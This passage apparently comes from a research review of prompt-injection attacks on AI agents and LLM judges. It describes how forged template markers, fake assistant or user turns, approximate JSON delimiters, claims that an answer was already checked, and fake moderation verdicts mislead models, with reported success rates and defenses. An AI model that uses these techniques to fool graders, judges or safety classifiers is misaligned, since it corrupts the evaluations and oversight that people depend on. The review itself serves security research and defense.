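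Splitting the markers also adds between 7 and 33 tokens, and an unusual token sequence can change a model's behavior by itself. The experiment therefore includes a matched version, which keeps the reserved tokens but splits ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result until the token count is the same. The value of the reserved tokens, which the paper calls the identity gap, is

Δ = ASR(matched) − ASR(split),

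where ASR is the attack success rate. A plain version replaces the markers with role labels in ordinary words. Zhan and colleagues ran 400 cases for each of InjecAgent's two attack types, three to five times each, and accepted a gap only if it was statistically significant in every run. The table shows the results for direct harm, in which the attacker wants the agent to use a harmful tool. The last column gives the gap for the other type, data stealing.

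| Model | Reserved | Matched | Split | Plain labels | Gap | Gap, data stealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 | 0.5 |

Without the reserved tokens, attack success fell by 39 to 66 percentage points on the first three models. The extra tokens can't explain this drop, since the matched version stayed within 1.7 points of the original attack on every model. On Llama and Seed-OSS, the split markers did worse than plain labels, so imitating the template gave the attacker no advantage there.

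The gap also appeared on AgentDojo, where attacks succeed less often. Across four kinds of task, it was 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B. In a second set of tasks, also run on Llama and Seed-OSS, the gap was positive in all ten combinations of model and task type. It ranged from 3.5 to 15.3 points on Llama and Seed-OSS, well below the gaps on InjecAgent.

Zhan and colleagues tested what gives a reserved token its effect by replacing only the input vector at each marker position. On Llama, the vector of a different reserved token kept the success rate at 96.1%. The vector of the nearest ordinary token gave 98.4%, as good as the original, while the average of the marker's subword vectors gave only 58.4%. The model apparently responds to a region of its vector space, and some ordinary tokens lie close enough to that region to have the same effect.

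An attacker can exploit this by respelling the markers. A search through 115 to 133 respellings per model found strings that contain no reserved token but bring the success rate on Llama back to 92.2%. The best respelling replaced each marker with an ordinary token whose vector lies near the reserved one's, so the string no longer looked like a template. On all four models, the best respelling's success rate on direct harm was within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the original attack's.

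Chat training seems to create much of the preference. In three pairs of models, the version trained for chat favored the reserved markers and the base version did not. Zhan and colleagues suggest that reserved markers occur in chat training only at real message boundaries, so their vectors come to signal that a new turn has begun.

Qwen3-8B was the exception, with a gap of 8.1 points for direct harm and one indistinguishable from zero for data stealing, because its results depended mostly on how the markers were spelled. Capitalizing the first letter of each split marker, which leaves the token count unchanged, lowered the success rate by 39 points. On the other models, the same change raised or lowered it by less than 10 points.

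Reasoning made Qwen3-8B more vulnerable to split markers. The model normally writes out some reasoning before it acts, and it seems to recognize the forged text as a turn during this step. With reasoning turned off, the success rate of attacks using split markers fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while the rate for reserved tokens rose slightly, widening the gap between the two to 49.8 points.

In an earlier experiment on the same model, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the markers into single characters, and the probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99% (*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*). They concluded that the attack depends on tag-like syntax and not on particular tokens.

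Zhan and colleagues applied the same split to their own cases, and actual success fell by 54 points. When they measured the probability using the earlier method, they again found almost no change on Qwen3-8B. Every selected case started above 99% on that measure, so there was little room to show a drop. On Llama, the same measure fell from 95.5% to 55.7%. The high starting values are a convincing explanation of the null result, although Zhan and colleagues tested it with their own forged block and not with Deng's.

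### How models tell who is speaking

A forged message can resemble a real one in its wording, even without reserved tokens. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer a text's source largely from how it sounds. They call the resulting error role confusion, in which untrusted text gains the authority of the role it imitates.

They measured it with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. To train the probes, they took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in turn in the markers of five roles: system, user, assistant, tool, and the model's private reasoning. Because the text was the same for every role, the probes could only learn how the markers affect the activations.

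The probes nevertheless responded to style. In a short conversation about gardening, the passages that gpt-oss-20b had written as private reasoning scored 85% on the reasoning probe with the correct markers. They scored 83% with no markers and 85% when the whole conversation was inside a user message. In 200 real conversations run through four models, user-written text still scored 76% to 88% as user text after Ye and colleagues put it inside tool markers.

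Position was another cue. The probes' system score fell with a token's distance from the start of the prompt, and inserting system markers didn't raise it.

To test whether role confusion changes behavior, Ye and colleagues attached fabricated reasoning to harmful requests, written in the style of each target model. Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of the requests when these were sent alone or with standard attacks, but with about 60% on average when the fabricated reasoning was attached. Absurd justifications, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). Rewriting the reasoning to keep the argument but remove the model's characteristic style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%, so the models evidently responded much more to the style than to the argument.

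A second test gave an agent a fixed command to upload a secret file. The command appeared in 212 framings, some of which stated that the following text came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the command scored lowest on the user probe and 70% in the group where it scored highest. This relationship also held among framings that all claimed to come from the user, so the explicit claim alone doesn't explain it. A framing might still raise both the probe score and the success rate without one causing the other.

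This suggests that a note written like the operator's instructions or the judge's own reasoning could fool a judge without any markers. Role markers also do little to help a judge whose template puts the rubric and the response in the same user message.

Ye and colleagues' conclusion that style overrides the markers is too strong as a general rule, because the reserved tokens in Zhan's experiment added more than 50 points on Llama without any change in wording. The probe study also wrapped a whole passage in real markers, while Zhan's attack put a reserved marker just before the instruction. A model could give little weight to a distant marker and still respond strongly to a close one.

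### Imitation markers on recent closed models

In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested whether imitations alone can fool models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They define role spoofing as attacks that impersonate the user. In their setup, text in tool results can't become real reserved tokens, so every forged marker reaches the model as ordinary text.

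Their injection begins with a fake assistant reply to the real tool result, as if the model had already finished the user's task. A fake user message then asks the model to repeat the first tool call and carry out a new task. The injection ends with a fake repeat of that call and the start of its output, so the real marker at the end of the tool result appears to close the fake output.

A model may refuse a task no matter who asks for it, so Edelman and colleagues also had the real user request each of the attacker's tasks after the model had finished the original one. Dividing the injection's success rate by the success rate of the genuine request shows how much of the user's authority the forgery obtained. They tested each model on over a hundred random pairs of tasks in AgentDojo's office setting.

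| Model | Ratio | Injection | Genuine request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

Four of the six models followed the forged user nearly as often as the real one. Opus 5's ratio above 100% is within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that the model follows the forged user more often than the real one.

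A second test used tasks that either a user or an attacker might request, such as forwarding an email or changing a thermostat, so refusals of obviously malicious requests played a smaller part. The injection succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%. That model was among the most easily fooled in AgentDojo, so resistance in one setting is weak evidence of resistance in another.

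These injections imitate both the wording of a user's message and the structure around it. To separate the two cues, Edelman and colleagues gave models a conversation and asked whether the message containing a certain snippet was a tool result. To test misleading content, they put several real messages into one message with no markers between them. To test fake structure, they filled the messages with random web text, so the wording gave no clue to the sender, and added imitation markers.

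Models differed in which cue fooled them more. Fake structure fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash but misleading content hardly ever did, while GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content. The results depended on the exact wording of the question, so they don't establish that a given model is always weaker to the same cue. They do suggest why an attack that combines both cues works on so many models.

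### Training against one cue leaves the other

Edelman and colleagues show how forged markers can still work on a model that developers have trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text. They trained a very small model on artificial conversations in which users, tools and the assistant each drew words from a different distribution. In the first phase, most documents had no boundaries, and the rest had boundaries made of ordinary tokens. The second phase introduced reserved markers.

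After these two phases, the model relied on content, so messages with misleading content fooled it but forged boundaries did not. A third phase trained it to respond correctly to messages with misleading content. It learned to resist them but became vulnerable to forged boundaries. The attack that combined both cues remained effective throughout.

A small transformer that they built by hand shows why the training data allowed this. It identifies the sender by looking for role words at the start of a message. The weight it gives to a role word includes the term

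s_real + η · s_fake,

where s_real and s_fake record whether a real or an imitation start marker comes just before the word, and η is a number between 0 and 1. With η = 0, the model always finds the true sender. With η = 1, it believes the most recent label, forged or not. But in conversations without imitation markers, s_fake is always 0, so the value of η makes no difference to the output. However many such conversations a developer collects, they can't teach the model to prefer the safe rule.

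Edelman and colleagues then tested the idea on Qwen3.5-27B, a full-sized open model. They trained one copy against misleading content and another against imitation markers, and asked each copy who had sent a given message. The test attacks did not appear in training. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against imitation markers |
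|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitations of other markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each copy resisted the kind of attack it had trained on but gained little or no resistance to the other. These results come from asking the models about authorship, and a model might answer correctly and still obey the forged message. Even so, a judge's trained resistance to persuasive notes is no evidence that it would also resist forged template sections.

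### Does the attack need a real reserved token?

Zhan's results suggest that an ordinary template forgery loses most of its effect without reserved tokens, at least on three of four models. Edelman's injections had no reserved tokens but worked nearly as well as real user messages on several models. Edelman and colleagues comment that the attack remains effective when "implemented correctly", attributing the difference to the quality of the forgery.

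Wording does explain part of it. Zhan and colleagues also tried a forged block that more closely resembles Edelman's injection. It contains a fake assistant message saying that the tool call succeeded, followed by the attacker's instruction as a user request. On Qwen3-8B, this block succeeded in about 94% of cases with or without reserved tokens, so the gap disappeared. On Llama, it succeeded every time with reserved tokens but only 45.4% of the time without them.

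The choice of models probably matters more. The two studies have no model in common, but both tested Qwen models and their results for that family agree. Imitation markers worked well on Qwen3-8B and always misled the untrained Qwen3.5-27B about the sender.

Model size doesn't seem to be the deciding factor, because Qwen3-32B had a larger gap than Qwen3-8B (18.0 points versus 8.1 for direct harm). Reasoning before acting isn't enough to prevent a large gap either, because GLM-4.5 also does this and had one of the largest. Running Edelman's full injection on Llama-3.1 and GLM-4.5 would help separate the effects of model and wording, but neither study did this.

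Access to reserved tokens is a less likely explanation. A provider might turn some forged markers into these tokens by mistake, and its customers couldn't tell. But this mistake would have to happen at several companies to explain the results, and it wouldn't explain the errors of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model whose tokens researchers can inspect.

Edelman's ratio compares a forged user request with a genuine one, which comes with real reserved markers, so it gives a rough idea of how much their absence matters. GPT-5.4 followed the forged request only 2 points less often than the genuine one, so reserved tokens could add little. Claude Sonnet 5 followed it 22 points less often, and the missing tokens could account for part of that gap. The comparison is less exact than Zhan's because the surrounding conversation also changes.

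So the attack doesn't need a reserved token, although one can make it far stronger on some open models. It is therefore worth closing the tokenizer gaps described in the previous section on a self-hosted judge, but attackers can still imitate delimiters with ordinary text. The same is true when a provider blocks reserved tokens in submitted text.

### Delimiters that only look right

The forged boundaries so far have separated one speaker from another, but models can also believe forged boundaries within a message, such as between two fields of a record. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that insert false data instead of instructions. An attacker might send an email whose body contains what looks like the end of that email and the start of a second one from someone the user trusts. The agent keeps working on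 the user's task but relies on a forged sender.

Many tools return such records as JSON, a format that puts names and values in quotation marks and groups them with curly braces. If an email contains a quotation mark, the tool escapes it by adding a backslash, so a JSON parser treats the mark as part of the email. Under JSON's rules, an attacker who can only write escaped quotation marks can't create a new field.

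Choi and colleagues tested whether language models follow this rule. They asked six models simple questions about tool results, such as who wrote the first comment, and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained the forged data. With escaped quotation marks, the forgeries succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases, depending on the model. Complete fake records worked much better than stray fake fields, which succeeded in 11.8% to 20.0% of cases.

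They then varied the delimiters on GPT-5.2:

| Delimiters in the forged JSON record | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Escaped quotation marks | 41.8% |
| Single quotation marks | 42.6% |
| Curly quotation marks | 43.3% |
| Dollar signs in place of quotation marks | 38.8% |
| Escaped quotation marks, with parentheses in place of braces | 35.8% |

A JSON parser would not accept any of these as the start of a new record, and the dollar sign doesn't resemble a quotation mark. The overall pattern of names and values was apparently enough. Choi and colleagues call the technique probabilistic delimiter injection, because an approximate delimiter can work some of the time.

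When the attacker forged a button in web-page data, the success rate ranged from 33.3% to 100% across the six models. The attacker used exact delimiters because real web agents don't escape them. When the researchers replaced some of the brackets with the wrong kind of bracket or with other characters, the success rate on GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to between 20.0% and 53.3%.

Escaping works only if the reader of the text applies the same rules as the program that wrote it. A JSON parser applies them, so a backslash is enough to mark a quotation mark as content rather than structure. A language model has only learned what records usually look like, so it can mistake an escaped record for a real one. Escaping also depends on a fixed list of dangerous characters, and if dollar signs can stand in for quotation marks, no short list covers every substitute. The escaped prompt still contains enough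 information to recover the true boundaries, but the model may not use it.

Escaping can still weaken an attack, as it did for several marker formats in the Handlebars experiment. When Deng and colleagues replaced the angle brackets in their forged template with HTML codes, the probability that Qwen3-8B made the attacker's tool call fell from 100% to 46%. Choi's JSON test had no version with unescaped quotation marks, so it doesn't show how much the backslashes helped.

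The surrounding format also affects whether the attack works. Edelman and colleagues repeated their attack with AgentDojo's default format, YAML, which also escapes the injected text. GPT-5.4 still followed the forged request 86.6% as often as a genuine one, but the attack failed on Claude Opus 5. In JSON, with quotation marks and line breaks escaped, the ratio was 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5.

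Forged data can also succeed where forged commands fail. When Choi and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 as an agent without added defenses, ordinary injected instructions succeeded in 0.2% of 935 attempts and false data in 49.1% of 108. Of these results, this is the closest to judging, where an attacker can gain a lot from a false fact. The note in the worked example falsely states that someone has already checked the answer, and it contains no command for the judge to disobey.

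## Experiments with forged template sections and fake verdicts on AI judges

Since 2024, researchers have tested forged template sections and fake verdicts on AI judges, with success rates from 0% to nearly 100%. Much of that range comes from differences in how judges report their verdicts and how studies count success.

### A constant response that beat GPT-4

The AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark ranks chatbots by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of a reference model across 805 instructions. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested it with a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the instruction. The null model never answers the question, so a human reader would never prefer it. GPT-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, was both the judge and the reference model.

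Attempts to persuade the judge had win rates below 1%, whether the response contained praise for its own accuracy, a claim to satisfy the rubric or an instruction to output a particular label. A handwritten response that imitated the judge template had a win rate of 76.8%.

The public template gives the instruction under one heading and lists two records under another, each with a label and an answer in triple quotation marks. The first record is labeled m and the second M, and the judge must output the label of the better answer. The null response closes its own record and tells the judge to disregard the outputs above. It then forges an instruction to output nothing and two new records with empty answers. The forged records are in reverse order, M before m, and the last one is unfinished, so the template's own closing marks complete it.

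The same string can win in either position:

| Part of the prompt, in order | Null response in second place | Null response in first place |
|---|---|---|
| Real instruction | The user's question | The user's question |
| Real records | m: reference answer; M: no real answer | m: no real answer |
| Forged instruction | Output nothing | Output nothing |
| Forged records | M: empty; m: empty | M: empty; m: empty |
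| Rest of the template | No further answers | M: reference answer |
| Label the judge picks | M, the null response | m, the null response |

When the null response is in second place, a judge that accepts the forged section compares two equally good empty answers to an instruction that requires no answer. GPT-4-1106-preview tends to favor whichever answer comes first. The first answer in the forged list is labeled M, which is the null response's label in the real template, so this tendency helps the null response.

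When the null response is in first place, the template's real second record comes after the forged ones. That record is labelled M and contains the reference answer, so the model labelled M seems to have given a full answer to an instruction to output nothing. The empty answer complies with the forged instruction and is labelled m, which is the null response's real label. A string that always favored the same letter would win at most 50% of the time under random positions, but this limit doesn't apply here because the winning letter changes with the string's position.

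The attack also contains a plain command to disregard the real outputs, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the forged structure. However, commands without any structure had almost no effect on the same judge.

The 76.8% is a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for judges' preference for long answers. The correction helped the short null response, but its raw win rate of 59.5% was still higher than the 51.3% of the best verified model on the leaderboard at the time.

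Zheng and colleagues adapted the response to two other benchmarks with the same judge. Its win rate was 67.2% on Arena-Hard-Auto, which also compares pairs of answers, and it averaged 7.75 out of 10 on MT-Bench, which rates single answers. The MT-Bench version contains a forged question that makes no request and a forged copy of the rating instructions that tells the judge to rate before explaining.

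### What optimization added

To strengthen the attack, Zheng and colleagues added a prefix of mostly meaningless tokens. They found it by random search, changing one token at a time and keeping the change if it made the judge more likely to choose the null model. The search used ten public instructions, none of them from the benchmark. With GPT-4 as judge, the prefix raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 76.8% to 86.5%, so most of the win rate came from the forged section.

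With Llama-3 judges, nearly all of the effect came from the prefix. The forged section alone had a length-controlled win rate of 2.9% on the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.4% on the 70-billion one, and adding the prefix raised both to about 95%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that forged instructions are less likely to mislead the Llama models because they are worse at following instructions in general. The smaller model's low win rate can't be explained by the lack of a preference for the first answer. If the model had accepted the forged section, it should have picked the null model in about half of the comparisons where both answers looked empty, but its raw win rate was only 1.4%.

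Optimized text can also work without imitating a template. Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, attacked two 3-billion-parameter judges in pairwise comparisons. Handwritten pleas to choose the attacker's answer succeeded about 5% of the time, random text 1% to 2%, and optimized suffixes 31% to 32%. A high success rate for an optimized string is therefore not evidence that a handwritten forgery would work on the same judge. Success rates for optimized text also vary widely between setups. For JudgeDeceiver, an optimization attack from 2024, Al Masoud and colleagues cite average success rates of 89% to 99% on four open models, while Maloyan and colleagues measured 23% to 24%.

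### What counts as success in RobustJudge

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents RobustJudge, a framework that tests a range of judges against 15 attacks. It inserts attack text into a deliberately poor answer. The Escape Characters attack puts characters such as line breaks before an injected instruction, so that the instruction seems to start a new part of the prompt. Fake Completion adds a made-up result, as if the judge had already finished its task, and then gives the judge a new task. The Combined Attack uses several such tricks in one text.

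The Combined Attack was the strongest of the 15 attacks on all four judges in machine translation. Its success rate was 94.55% when the judge scored one answer at a time and 51.06% when it compared the poor answer with a good reference. These rates measure different things, and the first is easy to misread.

For single answers, the study subtracts any change in the answer's actual quality from the change in its score:

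0.1 × (s′ − s) − (e′ − e)

Here s and s′ are the judge's scores out of 10 before and after the attack, and e and e′ are the corresponding quality scores, between 0 and 1, from a separate automatic measure. Any result above zero counts as a success. For example, if a poor translation's score rises from 3 to 4 and its measured quality stays the same, the result is 0.1, so the attack counts as a success even though the translation still has a low score.

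An attack can count even if the judge's score doesn't rise. If the attack text lowers the measured quality from 0.50 to 0.45 and the judge still gives a 3, the result is 0.05, which counts. The measure therefore detects judges that overlook damage to an answer as well as judges that give undeserved points. A rate of 94.55% does not mean that 94.55% of the poor answers passed.

The average size of the change is more informative than the success rate. Seven attacks had an overall success rate of 82.82% against GPT-5, but the average adjusted change was only 0.118, or about 1.2 points on the ten-point scale. Context Ignoring, a plain command to disregard earlier instructions, succeeded 99.72% of the time against OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b, with an average change equivalent to 8.6 points.

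The pairwise measure is stricter because the judge has to prefer a poor answer to a good one. Li, Xu and colleagues show each pair in both orders and average the two error rates. But a judge that always picked the first answer would have a 50% error rate with no attack, so a rate of 51.06% could include many errors that the attack didn't cause. The Combined Attack did outperform the other attacks on every judge, which position bias alone wouldn't explain.

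### The same attack in different templates

Li, Xu and colleagues also compared three widely used judge templates, again on machine translation with pairwise comparison. The table shows how often Fake Completion succeeded with each template and with a fourth that they optimized for robustness.

| Judge | Vanilla | Arena-Hard | Google Vertex | Optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 12.9% | 3.3% | 7.1% | 14.2% |
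| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0% | 39.2% | 27.5% | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 96.3% | 49.2% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7% | 0.0% | 73.3% | 1.7% |

None of the three existing templates was safest for every judge. Arena-Hard's was the safest for Llama-3.1-8B but the least safe for Mistral-7B. The optimized template helped most judges, but on OpenChat-3.5, the model used to develop it, the Fake Completion attack worked better against it than against Arena-Hard's. A template's test results on one judge therefore don't reliably predict how it will perform on another.

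The Combined Attack's success rate also depends on the setup. In this comparison, it averaged 20% to 27% across the four judges, depending on which of the three existing templates they used, versus 51.06% in the main experiment on the same kind of task.

The attacks' success also varied with the subject. Averaged over three attacks and four judges, poor answers beat good ones in 74.0% of code summarization comparisons and 69.6% of text summarization comparisons, but in only about 30% for logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. Judges may be easier to fool with a bad summary than with a wrong answer, although the results also differed widely between judges. For mathematics, the rate was 6.8% on Qwen2.5-7B and 60.0% on Mistral-7B.

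### A commercial judge resists the forgeries

Li, Xu and colleagues tried to repeat their results on PAI-Judge, a commercial grading service from Alibaba Cloud, and on its Plus version. Five of the handwritten attacks, including Escape Characters and Fake Completion, barely changed the scores. They did not test the Combined Attack, the strongest in the main experiment. Nobody outside Alibaba can tell whether the service filters its input, uses a more robust template or has a model that ignores such text.

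The researchers then let a small model rewrite the flawed answer repeatedly, using the service's scores as feedback. This didn't raise the scores reliably either. Adding a long, repetitive and irrelevant suffix to the rewritten answer did change the scores. PAI-Judge's overall score varied between about 4 and 8 out of 10 depending on the suffix's length. The Plus version's was about 1 for inputs of 1,005 or 1,585 characters, but about 8 at 2,000 characters.

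These results come from a single answer, so they show that the service can fail in this way but not how often. The jumps also make the attack hard to use, since an author who misjudges the length could lower their own score. The weakness has little to do with forged boundaries, because the suffix did not imitate any part of a template.

### Right-or-wrong grading under automated attack

Because a handwritten attack may happen to suit one template better than another, Gros and Gleave ran the same automated search against every judge and prompt layout. An attacking model proposed a string, which replaced the response on 20 questions. The model then received the success rate and a few of the judge's outputs and tried again. After seven rounds, they tested the best string on 60 new questions. Three attacking models with six runs each produced 18 strings for every combination of judge, task and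 layout, and the reported rate is the average over these strings. Because each string had to work on every question, it couldn't contain a real solution.

Gros and Gleave tested seven judges on maths grading, single ratings and pairwise comparison, using five layouts. The simplest layout puts everything in one user message. Another moves the grading instructions to the system message. The tool layout also does this, but presents the response as the result of a made-up tool call, which gives it the role with the least authority. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank system messages above user messages and give tool results no authority, so Gros and Gleave expected the tool layout to help. The last two layouts add a warning that the response may be adversarial and that the judge should treat it strictly as text to evaluate.

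The table shows how often the judge marked the attack string as a correct answer to a maths problem.

| Judge | One message | System message | System + warning | Tool result | Tool + warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 43% | 2% | 60% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71% | 75% | 65% | 97% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 66% | 36% | 91% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 57% | 52% | 91% | 85% |
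| Gemma 4 26B | 48% | 26% | 34% | 53% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 50% | 52% | 36% | 80% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89% | 91% | 81% | 100% | 99% |

The same judges were at least 99.5% accurate in every layout when Gros and Gleave gave them the bare reference answer or a deliberately wrong one. Testing a judge only on such answers would therefore have missed the problem.

The successful strings usually repeated the verdict the attacker wanted. This was followed by either a claim that the answer had already been checked, for instance that an automatic comparison with the reference had found a match, or a message written as if it came from an authority that could overrule the judge. An attacker can use either strategy without forging a delimiter.

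Mathematics was among the safer subjects in RobustJudge but the easiest target here, probably more because of the form of the verdict than the subject. In RobustJudge's pairwise test, the judge could choose a correct answer over the bad one. In right-or-wrong grading, a false claim that the answer matches is enough to fool a judge that doesn't make the comparison itself.

Results also varied widely around the averages, because some searches found a nearly perfect string and others found nothing. For GPT-5.4 with instructions in the system message, the average was 43%, but a quarter of the strings succeeded on about 90% of questions or more. An attacker who can test several strings before submitting one would do much better than the average.

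### Why the tool result made things worse

Across all three tasks, Gros and Gleave made 60 comparisons between a tool layout and a layout without tools. The tool layout was clearly more vulnerable in 29 and clearly less vulnerable in 1, while the other 30 showed no reliable difference. On maths grading, it was more vulnerable in 17 of 21.

Gros and Gleave suspect that models learn to rely on tools for facts. A search engine or a calculator is usually more accurate than the user, so a model has good reason to believe its output, even if it should never follow instructions in it. A claim that a check has already succeeded looks like a fact a tool would report. This would explain why a role with no authority to give instructions can still make a false statement more convincing. They didn't test the explanation, but it fits the high success rates for false data in agent experiments.

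In both tool layouts, unlike in real use, the developer wrote the tool call into the prompt, and the tool's only function was to return the response. Gros and Gleave suggest that a realistic sequence, such as an agent opening a file that contains the response, might have a different effect.

### Warnings and reasoning

On GPT-5.4, the warning lowered the attack's success rate from 43% to 2% when the response was in a user message, but had no effect when the response was a tool result. On Sonnet 4.6, the warning worked better when the response was a tool result, lowering the rate from 91% to 28%.

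Gros and Gleave made 42 comparisons with and without a warning, and found a reliable improvement in 7, a reliable deterioration in 3 and no reliable change in the other 32. Five of the improvements were on maths grading. All three deteriorations were on single ratings with the response in a tool result, including one on Sonnet 4.6, where the rate rose from 82% to 91%. A warning that works on one task may not help on another, even with the same model.

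Gros and Gleave reran the maths attacks on GPT-5.4 mini with a medium amount of reasoning before the verdict. The success rate fell from 71% to 25% in the single-message layout and from 97% to 27% in the tool layout. With the warning, it fell to 11% in the system-message layout and 8% in the tool layout. The attack strings came from searches against the model without this setting, and a new search might find better ones. Still, a judge that first compares the response with the reference is harder to fool with a claim that someone else has already compared them.

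### Pairwise comparison

Success rates were much lower when the attack string had to beat a strong answer from OpenAI's o3-mini. Outside the tool layouts, they stayed below 10% for every judge except Qwen3-8B, which reached 19%. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 0% in the single-message layout and at most 8% in any layout. Qwen3-8B again did worst with tool results, with a 53% attack success rate.

Some of this protection came from assigning positions at random. Gros and Gleave repeated the test on the two GPT models with the string always in position B. For GPT-5.4 mini with a warning in the system message, the success rate rose from 3% to 42%. Fixing the position can at most double the success rate of a string that always favors B, so the larger increase suggests that it also made good strings easier to find. GPT-5.4 with the same warning stayed at 0%.

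Random order is easy to implement and clearly useful, but Zheng's null response shows that it isn't a complete defense, because a string that changes the meaning of both labels can win in either position. The automated search in this study apparently found nothing comparable against the stronger judges, although it had only seven rounds to build such a string.

### When the parser reads the wrong number

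On the rating task, much of the apparent weakness was in the verdict parser, which records the first bracketed number even if the judge is only quoting it. Gros and Gleave reran the whole search with a parser that takes the last bracketed number. The attacker optimized for the new parser, so outdated attack strings don't fully explain the improvement.

| Judge | One message, first number | One message, last number | Tool result, first number | Tool result, last number |
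|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 16% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 4% | 17% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 1% | 82% | 21% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 56% | 8% | 60% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 67% | 1% | 66% | 28% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 33% | 96% | 95% |

Sonnet 4.6 looked like one of the weakest judges with the original parser, but with the new parser it was among the strongest in the single-message layout, without any change to the model or template. In most of the attacks that the original parser counted as successful, Sonnet 4.6 had probably quoted the attacker's number and then rejected the response. The table leaves out Haiku 4.5 because its unusual output format made its rates unreliable.

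With the first-number parser, Sonnet 4.6 had appeared about equally vulnerable in the single-message and tool layouts. With the last-number parser, the rates were 1% in the single-message layout and 21% in the tool layout. The tool layout was clearly more vulnerable in 11 of 18 comparisons using the last-number parser.

Taking the last number in free text can still pick the wrong one, since an attacker might get the judge to end with a quotation. The maths and pairwise tests already used the last match, so this kind of parser error can't explain the high rates on maths grading.

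### Fake verdicts on newer judges

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests forgeries on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, three GLM models from China and Jev, a commercial judge that returns probabilities instead of text. The forgeries add structured fields to the submitted text, such as a fake record from an earlier moderation step saying that the content is safe. An attack succeeds if the judge passes content it would otherwise have flagged.

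A forged earlier verdict got 2% to 9% of flagged requests for harmful help past the five language models and none past Jev. The 2% to 9% may be mostly noise, because the language models changed their decision on 5% to 9% of unaltered requests when Li, Huang and colleagues sent them again. Few other studies report this baseline, and without it a success rate of a few percent is hard to interpret.

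With phishing emails, however, a payload that combined two forgeries, one of them a fake verdict attributed to an earlier moderation step, got 33% of flagged emails past GPT-6 Astra, 29% past Jev and 28% past GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 11% past the GLM models. When GPT-6 Astra judged the same emails again without an attack, it changed its decision only 4% of the time. It flagged 64 of the 100 phishing emails before the attack, so the payload would leave about 43 flagged.

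Among the individual fields tested on Jev, one that reported a harmless result from a spam check got 10% of the flagged emails through, and one that gave the threat level as "none" got 13% through. A claim of administrator approval and a fake system message got only 3% to 5% through. As in the maths grading experiment, a false finding about the content helped the attacker, and here it worked better than false claims of authority.

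Li, Huang and colleagues attribute the gap between the tasks to the kind of judgment each requires. A harmful request usually breaks an explicit rule, but a judge has to recognize phishing from several weak signs, such as the sender, the links and the tone. A fake spam check may count as one more sign. They tested only one task of the second kind, so this explanation is a plausible guess. It also doesn't extend easily to maths grading, which has a definite answer but was highly vulnerable in Gros and Gleave's study.

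### What has changed since 2024

The 2024 attack made the judge answer a different question, while the most successful strings in Gros and Gleave's maths test gave it false information about the original question. Plain claims failed in Zheng's pairwise test in 2024, and Gros and Gleave also found low success rates for pairwise comparison in 2026. Gros and Gleave's high rates for plain claims come from right-or-wrong grading, which Zheng and colleagues didn't test, so these results don't show that attackers no longer need forged sections.

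The closest comparison over time is on Arena-Hard. Zheng's forged section, without an optimized prefix, had a 67.2% win rate there with GPT-4-1106-preview as the judge. With GPT-5.4 as the judge and random positions, the automated search averaged at most 8% in any layout. Newer judges are probably harder to fool in this format, but the drop can't be credited to them alone, because the 2026 test also used a newer version of the benchmark, a stronger reference answer, and attacks from a short search rather than a response that a person had designed around the template.

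In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, Kanwat (2026) found that small safety classifiers can still end up grading a forged second task instead of the real one, but that forged verdicts alone have little effect on them.

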